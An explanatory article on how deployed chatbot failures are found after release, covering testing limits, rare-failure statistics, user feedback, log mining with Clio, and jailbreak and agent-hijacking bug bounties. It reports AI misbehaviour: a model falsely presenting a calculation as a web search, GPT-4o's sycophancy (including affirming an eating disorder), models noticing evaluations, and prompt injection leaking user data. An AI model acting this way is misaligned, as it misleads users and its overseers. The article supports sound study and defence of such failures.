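# How AI model failures missed by testing are found after release: user reports, bug bounties and jailbreak communities

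## What does testing before release leave uncovered?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from an enormous body of text and use them to reply to whatever a person types. Before a company releases a new model, its staff test it for wrong, harmful or dishonest replies, and outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute sometimes test it too. After release, people type things that no tester tried, and some of the replies are bad in ways that nobody at the company knew about. These failures may come to light through user complaints, programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, private warnings from researchers, or online groups that trade ways around a model's safeguards. How much these people have left to find depends on the model's pre-release coverage, meaning the kinds of input that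 the developer and its outside testers tried before launch.

### How a developer builds its tests

A safety test is mostly a long list of prompts. The tester sends each one to the model, and a person or a second model grades the reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, describe the usual mix in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*: handwritten prompts, synthetic prompts, and real user messages that testers choose because they are difficult, hostile or high-stakes. One of OpenAI's standing test sets, Challenging Prompts, consists of real messages that made an earlier model misbehave.

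Hard cases are useful for testing how a model holds up under strain, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of forbidden content whose frequency had changed by at least half between successive GPT-5 models. Challenging Prompts, a set of hard cases, had correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 7 of 13 cases, about the same as chance.

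Evaluation sets are also small. They typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). They are also limited by what their writers know. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, estimated that these systems reach about a billion people and tens of languages, and doubted that company teams have a fluent speaker of each language.

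Tests are also often easy to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked it to sort evaluations from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every conventional test suite as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations, mostly based on obvious cues such as exam-style wording. This shows only that the model can distinguish tests when asked to, not that it behaves differently in them. However, in tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends), GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real traffic.

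### Failure regions and confident errors

Software testers have long known that the inputs that make a program fail tend to cluster. They call the part of the input space where a program fails a failure region. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) illustrates three shapes for a program that takes two numbers: a solid block, a thin strip, and scattered points. The region's shape and location are fixed once the programmer finishes the code, but nobody knows them before testing.

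A language model's inputs don't vary along such clear axes. A failure region is a set of similar inputs on which the model behaves wrongly, such as questions about infant drug doses in Portuguese. A single bad answer may be a fluke or may be part of a larger failure region. The layout of these regions differs between models. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mapped unsafe behaviour in three models and found a broad plateau of it in one and scattered pockets in another.

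Models often give confident answers even in such places, and an example from image recognition shows why. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) imagine a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the program may learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. It would make the same mistake with every white dog, because the training pictures systematically left them out.

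Lakkaraju and colleagues call these confident errors unknown unknowns, and errors made with low confidence known unknowns. A developer can send low-confidence cases to a person for review. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains that nobody asks a person about the cases where the system is certain, so the confident errors go unnoticed. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost therefore challenged human workers to find them, an early approach similar to a bug bounty.

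Language models that reason in writing before they answer may fail in a comparable way. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) proposes two patterns. The model either commits early to a wrong line of reasoning or never settles, with its uncertainty growing until the end. Only the second pattern gives a reader much warning in the later steps.

### What ten thousand clean replies prove

If a developer sends 10,000 independent test prompts and finds no failure, the 95% upper limit on the model's failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. This follows from the chance that n independent prompts all pass, which is (1 − p)^n when the true failure rate is p. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented this rule to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero. After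 n operations without the complication, where n is more than 30, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 3/n. For a model that handles a billion messages a day, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures daily.

The limit holds only for inputs that come from the same source as the test prompts, in the same proportions. A test of 10,000 exam questions in English sets no limit on the failure rate in casual Swahili conversation. If a test mixes languages, small subgroups get their own, much looser limits. For example, if 50 of the 10,000 prompts are in Swahili, the limit for Swahili is 3 in 50, or 6%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule in this way to age and sex groups in drug trials.

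A result of zero failures also depends on how well the test detects them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thorough the search for harm was before drawing conclusions from a zero. Similarly, a model may appear honest because the grader misses subtle lies. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using the upper bound on a rate as the rate itself, in order to be cautious, may backfire in later calculations. For instance, a developer that entered 3/n for every danger on its list would rank the least-tested dangers highest.

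If the 10,000 test prompts are drawn at random from real traffic, there is about a 0.1% chance that any of them hits a failure region that users enter once in every 10 million messages. A 95% chance would take about 30 million prompts. Yet at a billion messages a day, users would enter that region about 100 times a day. ChatGPT had reached a billion queries a day by December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts the mid-2025 figure at more than 2.5 billion, at which users would enter the region more than 250 times a day. The audience has grown since then, and OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

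Actual test sets are not random draws, so a small set will contain the region where a model fails if a tester thought of it, while a set ten times the size may well miss it if nobody did.

Testers can miss a failure even when they try a prompt that can cause it. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a dangerous answer on another. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, and they found many prompts for which this was above zero but below 1%. A tester who tries such a prompt once will almost always miss the behaviour.

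### Testing on real traffic

Developers can do better than a fixed list by testing on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. This method got 12 out of 13 on the comparison where Challenging Prompts got 7. It would also have exposed a new fault in GPT-5.1 that they call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, but they ran that check only after GPT-5.1 had shipped with the fault. When they later forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do this, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which can presumably be fixed.

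Sample size is harder to fix. After GPT-5.4 came out, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 samples of its real traffic and found no new type of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would catch any type that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new types at once. Under those assumptions, the result rules out, at 95% confidence, new types more common than about 0.003%, which is nearly seven times the limit given by the simple 3/n rule. A type just below the 0.003% limit could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure arising once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

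The study also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and everything that came through OpenAI's API or its coding tool. Old conversations also represent new ones imperfectly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many distinct tasks.

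Jones and colleagues instead estimated how likely each query in a small sample was to elicit a harmful response, then used the highest probabilities to project how high they would go in a much larger sample. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to worry, but they assume that both samples come from the same source, so they cannot reveal failures on kinds of queries that the small sample could not have included.

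### From a failure to an understanding of it

A failure occurs, someone notices it, someone reports it, and the developer understands it. These are separate events, though people often talk as if they were one, and many failures are never noticed.

Williams and colleagues ran an automated grader on real GPT-5.2 traffic, and it flagged made-up facts in about 268 of every 100,000 replies. People who ask a question usually don't know the answer, so they may well not notice an invented date. Calculator hacking, in which the model falsely presents a calculation as a search, is even harder to spot because the sum may be correct.

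People who notice a failure don't reliably report it. Longpre says that a user, journalist or researcher who finds a flaw tends to do one of three things: keep quiet because they don't know where to send it, email a single company, or post it on social media to avoid losing credit. The reporting rate is the share of failures that someone notices and reports to the developer, who then reads the report. If any of these steps often fails, the rate is low. The reporting rate and the volume of traffic together determine how long a failure stays hidden.

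Even a report that someone reads may explain little. Staff who retry a prompt that triggers a failure 1% of the time will usually see nothing wrong. If they do reproduce the failure, they have one example and still need to find out which other prompts cause it. This is why Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want reports to include timestamps, steps for reproducing the flaw and, if it is in the model's output, figures on how often it appears.

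The number of reported failures also doesn't show how many failures occur. Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes official drug safety guidance that tells companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from the rate of voluntary reports.

### Who finds failures after release

Ordinary users come across failures while using a model for something else. Together, their messages cover real use in its real proportions, which no test set does. They therefore try common kinds of input far more often than a kind that appears once in 10 million messages.

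Those proportions matter little to adversarial searchers, who look for the worst case. They can repeatedly target kinds of input that ordinary users almost never try. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 tries. Many of these searchers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works on only a few forbidden requests, while a universal one works on a wide range of them.

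Some safeguards are trained into the model, and others sit outside it. A safety classifier is an automated system outside the model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can let a dangerous request through, which is the error adversarial searchers look for. It can also block harmless requests, an error called overblocking that ordinary users run into.

In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user plants text in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The text makes the model act against the user's wishes, for instance by passing on private files. The user's request and the model's reply may both look normal.

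A discovery channel is a way for someone who can act on a failure in a released model to learn of it. The main channels differ in what the people looking for failures can see and where their findings go.

| Who is looking | Why | What they can see | Who receives the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, through user reports (complaints, ratings and flags) | They want help with a task and run into the failure | Their own conversations | The developer, or the public if they post it |
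| Entrants in a model bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for showing that a model or its safeguards fail in a specified way | Money and reputation | Replies from whatever the programme's rules put in scope | The developer, or a platform that handles reports for it |
| Independent researchers, through coordinated disclosure (a private report first, publication after an agreed time) | Knowledge, publication, public safety | Replies to large batches of prompts, often from several companies' models, but seldom private logs | One or more developers, later the public |
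| Jailbreak communities | Curiosity, status, or a wish for the forbidden output | Replies from any model open to them, and one another's posts | Other members, and any developer that reads along |
| The developer's own staff, through audits of live traffic | Measurement and repair | The conversations that privacy rules let them analyse, sometimes with the model's hidden reasoning | The developer's own teams |

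Staff who audit live traffic don't need a user to notice and report a failure, but they do need some idea of what counts as wrong, and they see only the traffic they have access to. Bounty hunters can try whatever they like, but Longpre and Appel observe that developers' bounties often cover only security flaws, so an entrant who found a model inventing medical facts might have nowhere to report it.

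## How do ordinary users bring failures to light?

When a chatbot gives a bad reply, the user can click a thumbs-down, press a report button, write to customer support, post about it online, or tell the chatbot it has made a mistake, but many users do none of these things.

### What the developer learns from each route

A thumbs-down takes a second to give and is attached to one reply, so staff can look up what the model wrote if the user's privacy settings allow it. But it doesn't show whether the user objected to a false claim, a refusal, the tone, or a correct answer they didn't like, all of which may have prompted it. Developers also tend to use ratings as totals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company compares overall thumbs-up and thumbs-down figures when it tries out a new model on a small share of its users. A fault that affects one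 conversation in a million won't shift those figures.

Users who click a report button usually pick a category, such as harmful or illegal content, which makes triage (sorting reports by validity, novelty and seriousness) easier. But the developer wrote the categories with known problems in mind, so a new kind of failure is likely to end up under "other". A support ticket gives the user room to explain, but it typically goes first to accounts and billing staff, who may not be able to tell a fault in the model from a misunderstanding. The user may also leave out the exact prompt, without which engineers will struggle to investigate.

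Public posts reach other users as well as the developer. If strangers reply that they have seen the same thing, that is early evidence of a failure region rather than one bad answer. But a screenshot rarely shows the earlier messages, the user's custom instructions or what the chatbot has saved from previous chats, any of which may have caused the reply. Funny and shocking failures also spread much further than dull ones, whatever their importance.

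### Complaints inside the conversation

Ratings and reports are explicit feedback, which users deliberately send to the developer. Users also react to replies as they chat, by objecting, rephrasing or saying thanks. Researchers often call these reactions implicit feedback, because users address them to the chatbot and the developer has to find them in the conversations.

For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend searched by hand for user feedback in the first 300 multi-turn conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, and 77 of those contained feedback, with 101 instances in total. In 37 instances the user repeated or rephrased the request, and in 24 the user asked for clarification. Users told the model outright that it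 was wrong in only 31 instances, 18 of which included a correction. The remaining nine were praise.

These counts don't show how many errors users let pass without comment, but an older dataset gives some indication. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, annotators had marked 48 errors, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues report only 11 instances of feedback, or about one for every four errors. They think people give newer models more feedback because they expect more from them and talk to them more naturally.

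No company can read millions of chats by hand, so the search has to be automatic, which introduces errors. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model look for feedback in the same conversations, it marked 134 passages. Only 58 of these were right, and it missed 43 of the 101 real ones. They then ran it on the whole collection and extracted 173,859 examples from 115,312 conversations, a total best treated as a rough estimate.

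Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, and found feedback in more than half of the messages at later turns. The rate in chats generally is probably lower, because about two thirds of the conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The other 34 were a random sample from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Liu and colleagues also found that most complaints weren't about refusals, which made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common among replies that drew complaints as among the rest.

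The title of their paper calls this feedback a noisy learning signal, partly because of what users praise. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read them and found that users often praised the model for answering an improper request it might have refused. Some users were in the middle of a jailbreak and used praise to encourage the model to go further. Training a model to produce more of whatever users praise would therefore reward some of the failures its developer wants to remove.

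Training models on user complaints gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues took replies that users had complained about and had a stronger model write new ones, either with the complaint in view or from the original question alone. They then trained two small models on the new replies. The models trained on complaint-based replies did better in three of four comparisons on a test of short questions, but worse in all four on a test of longer and harder questions.

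Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the fault lies in how the feedback was graded, since the feedback itself is good. They first separated complaints about faults from personal preferences. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan tells the developer nothing about what other people need. A model classified 48% of complaints as containing something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The researchers then had two models revise 1,000 replies with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

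Next they took the cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, and asked another model which of the two revisions was better. It chose the fixed one 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. If this is right, users notice faults that automated graders miss, which matters to developers who use models to grade their tests.

The figures from real chats are unreliable, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran the experiment on replies in which they had planted errors, and there the agreement rose to 0.81. Complaints still helped on these replies, raising the fix rate from 86% to 96% and from 43% to 78%. The grader also did better than on real chats, choosing the fixed reply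 55% and 81% of the time. The evidence that complaints carry useful information is therefore strong, but the worst figures for the graders may be partly an artefact.

Users can complain in a conversation only if they write again, and often they don't. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it classified 63% as involving some kind of failure. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, while 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. A monitoring system that relied on complaints and corrections would have caught about one failure in eight.

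Claude assigned these labels, and GPT-5.4 agreed with 94% of them in a sample of 10,000, which shows consistency more than accuracy. The most common kind of invisible failure was the "walkaway", where the user abruptly leaves. Satisfied users leave too, so counting a walkaway as a failure depends heavily on Claude's judgement that the reply was bad. In addition, 63% of the conversations were a single question and answer, with no later message in which the user could object. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell, but only to 50%.

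WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of its one-question conversations. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures still counted as invisible. This second finding is weak evidence about users, since no user saw the new replies or could complain about them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault usually called sycophancy. Within days OpenAI published a short account of what went wrong, and on 2 May it published a much fuller one.

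The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Reward signals score the model's replies during this stage of training, which then makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour more agreeable replies. It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of past chats made the problem worse in some cases.

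Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts and no real users, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mainly concerned direct harm by malicious users rather than flattery of ordinary ones. In an A/B test, the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it, judging by how their ratings, preferences and usage compared with everyone else's.

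The only warning came from expert testers, who chat with each new model to get a feel for it. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. None of that work had become a release test, so OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against the good results. It went with the A/B figures over its testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

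| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors early use, including user feedback, and concludes by Sunday that the model is misbehaving |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each chat) to reduce the flattery |
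| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

Users also complained publicly. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, objected that the model called its users brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, recounts a more worrying case reported by Bloomberg, in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and got replies that celebrated hunger. By 30 April several journalists had contacted the software developer Simon Willison (2025) about the story.

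The first fix came about three days after the rollout began, which is very quick. The fault was in the model's default personality, so people could run into it whatever they were asking about, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. They could also recognise the fault without any expertise. Users are less likely to encounter or recognise a rare or subtle fault.

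Users' complaints helped expose a fault that users' ratings had helped cause. The A/B test was unlikely to catch it because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that OpenAI had just used in training. A model trained to earn approval will tend to score well on a measure of approval, even if it has learned to earn it by flattery. In its first account, OpenAI blamed the fault on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Someone rating a single reply may enjoy a compliment, and notice only after days of compliments that the model praises every idea. They can describe that pattern in a written complaint, but not by rating one reply.

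Written feedback can mislead as well as ratings can, as it did with the jailbreakers that Liu and colleagues found. OpenAI mentions user feedback among the signals it watched over the weekend but doesn't say which kind alerted it, so ratings may have helped. A developer that trains on one kind of feedback probably needs a different kind to check the result. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

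### When users investigate together

A single user who suspects a fault often can't tell whether it is real. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when users try to find out. The title is their term for how people detect, examine and make sense of harmful machine behaviour during ordinary use. The researchers collected 15 cases, none involving a modern chatbot, and examined four closely.

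Their fullest example is Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which chose the part of a large picture to show in a preview. In September 2020 a user posted screenshots of a video call to show that Zoom was failing to recognise a darker-skinned colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only the user, who had lighter skin, even after he swapped the two sides of the picture.

Other users then began running their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell, who is white, and Barack Obama, who is Black, at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, but the preview still showed him when another test swapped it with Obama's blue one. People then varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs. Twitter had tested the tool for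 bias before using it, but users were posting pictures its staff hadn't anticipated. After wide press coverage, the company said it would rely less on the algorithm and give users more control over cropping.

Shen and colleagues divide such audits into four phases: somebody notices a problem, they tell others, the group forms and tests explanations, and, if things go well, the company fixes it. Many audits stop partway. In January 2019, for example, another user had pointed out that the same algorithm cut off the heads of two women in a picture while keeping those of two men, but only a handful of people joined in and little came of it. Shen and colleagues consider several explanations for why the later audit went further, including the prominence of Black Lives Matter in 2020, but don't settle on one.

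The attention an audit gets is a poor measure of whether it is right. Business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. They discussed this for years on Yelp's forums, and nearly 700 lawsuits followed, but nobody proved the claim. Guests on Booking.com correctly noticed that a hotel with the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10. The site gave them no way to talk to one another and the case got little publicity, but Booking.com eventually changed its scoring. Shen and colleagues found their 15 cases by searching news and social media, so their collection can't show how many correct suspicions never spread.

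This kind of investigation is harder with chatbots than with Twitter's image previews, where anyone could post the same picture and see the same result. Two people who send a chatbot the same prompt may get different replies, partly by chance and partly because their settings and past chats differ. A second user may therefore fail to reproduce a real fault, or may mistake a fluke for confirmation. Users also may not know that the model has changed. OpenAI did not proactively announce its April 2025 update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

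### Looking for patterns that nobody reported

Developers can also search their records of conversations without waiting for a complaint. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, is designed to reveal patterns across millions of conversations without anyone having to read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

A model first describes features of each conversation, such as its language and what the user wanted done. Clio then turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are close together. A model looks at samples from each group and writes a title and summary. Finally, Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, which an analyst can explore on a map. To protect privacy, the models are instructed to leave out identifying details, and Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations. Tamkin and colleagues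 tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In one such search, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they showed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Nobody in those chats had a reason to complain. Anthropic also ran Clio after the October 2024 launch of a Claude model that could operate a computer, because its staff knew they couldn't predict every way people would use it.

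Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with how often the classifiers had flagged it. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and where they disagreed, one was probably wrong. The classifiers had flagged harmless conversations, such as requests for help with CVs, questions about network programming, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method treats Claude's score as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

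By 2026 Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and their percentages. The Stanford team's early results showed that friction between users and Claude was common but often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted. Counting every objection as a failure would therefore overstate the number of failures.

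The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams instead practised on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude traffic. Anthropic passes signs of rule-breaking to its safety staff. It did not show the outside teams the categories that described how users had got around its safeguards.

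These searches leave out some conversations. Anthropic says the pilot used no data from its business plans or from customers who build their own products on Claude. Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT traffic used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The searches could therefore miss a fault that appears mainly in a hospital's or a bank's software.

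Chat logs also don't record what happens after the last message. If someone follows bad medical advice and is harmed, the conversation may still look like a success. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

Clio is weakest on rare failures because it looks for patterns across many conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would form a large enough group only after about 500 million conversations.

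## What do bug bounties and prize contests find?

Model bug bounties and prize contests pay people to look for failures, and someone who spends weeks looking may find one too rare for a tool like Clio to detect. Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security holes, and AI developers have copied the idea, often receiving reports through the same platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Unlike most security holes, though, a model's bad behaviour often isn't a mistake that an engineer can find and correct.

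### How a model bounty works

Anthropic runs a continuing bounty for jailbreaks, with terms set out in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They then get a list of harmful biology questions and free access to Anthropic's most advanced model, protected by the same classifiers as the public version.

The bounty covers only universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed information about biological threats. A jailbreak that got the model to write ransomware would earn nothing. Anthropic has opened a separate HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Staff grade the answers to the biological questions for accuracy and detail, and the bounty pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on the grade.

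A fixed list of questions makes judging manageable, because every entrant faces the same task and the graders know what a dangerous answer would contain. But the results apply only to the subject of the list.

Entrants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to describe the questions, the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. These rules help keep working techniques from spreading, but they also prevent outsiders from knowing how many jailbreaks the programme has found unless Anthropic publishes the number.

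### What OpenAI pays for

In April 2023 OpenAI opened a bounty that paid between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws. Its exclusions included jailbreaks and getting the model to say bad things or explain how to do them, according to the technology site htxt.co.za. OpenAI asked people to report such problems through a separate form. Its reason, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, was that they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This objection is reasonable, because an engineer can usually correct the code of a website that leaks passwords and check that the leak has stopped, whereas blocking one wording of a jailbreak may leave similar wordings that still work.

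In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but aren't conventional security flaws. It mainly concerns agents, which are models that can browse the web, use other software and act for the user. Entrants can earn a reward by showing that an attacker's text makes one of OpenAI's agents do something harmful or leak the user's private information. The attack must work at least half the time. The programme also covers replies that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of evading bans or controls on automated accounts. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

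The public programme still excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, a valid report must describe something OpenAI can fix through clear steps, because the company won't pay for general suggestions for improvement. The 2023 reasoning therefore still largely applies. Agent hijacking has probably come into scope because it resembles a security flaw, with an attacker, a victim and a particular product to fix.

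OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks through private programmes. One, described in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), opened to vetted applicants in April. They had to find a single prompt that, in a new chat, would make the model answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions without triggering moderation. Only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app, was in scope. The first person to succeed would get $25,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial successes. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, replies and findings. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, raised the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6, which became the only model in scope after 27 July.

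OpenAI increased its bounties again in November 2026, but the increase was for security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives one of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, for which the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. That is slightly more than OpenAI pays for a universal biology jailbreak and almost seven times its top reward for hijacking an agent.

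### Google and other developers

Google's rules resemble those of OpenAI's public safety programme. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws such as AI products taking harmful actions on an attacker's behalf or leaking a user's emails. It pays more for the same flaw in Google Search than in NotebookLM, a less prominent product. It doesn't pay for jailbreaks that produce forbidden content, or for made-up facts.

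The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in mid-2025. The institute found that Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security problems, and it listed no bounty for universal jailbreaks at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Some of these companies may have changed their policies since.

| Programme | What it mainly pays for | Highest reward | Does it cover jailbreaks? |
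|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Conventional security flaws | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | No |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | No, with case-by-case exceptions |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Answers to a fixed set of biology questions | $50,000 | Universal ones only |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Answers to a fixed set of biology questions | $35,000 | Universal ones only |
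| Google's AI bounty | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of user data, theft of models | $20,000 | No |

A narrow jailbreak earns nothing under most of these rules, and neither does a wrong drug dose, unless a company makes an exception.

### Why a failure has to be repeatable

Developers want attacks that work reliably because engineers can't easily investigate an attack they can't reproduce, or check whether they have fixed it. Requiring reliability also helps filter out bad reports, which have become so common that the open-source project curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026.

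Attackers don't need the same reliability. A prompt injection that hijacks one agent in ten will hijack about a hundred if it's on a web page that a thousand agents read. OpenAI's threshold would exclude that attack, even though it could do far more damage than one that works every time on a page that few agents read.

The threshold is also hard to apply to attacks that work roughly half the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the number of tries. If staff tried each attack ten times and required five successes, they would reject an attack with a true success rate of 50% about 38% of the time. They would accept one with a true rate of 30% about 15% of the time. More tries would reduce both errors but take more staff time and computing power.

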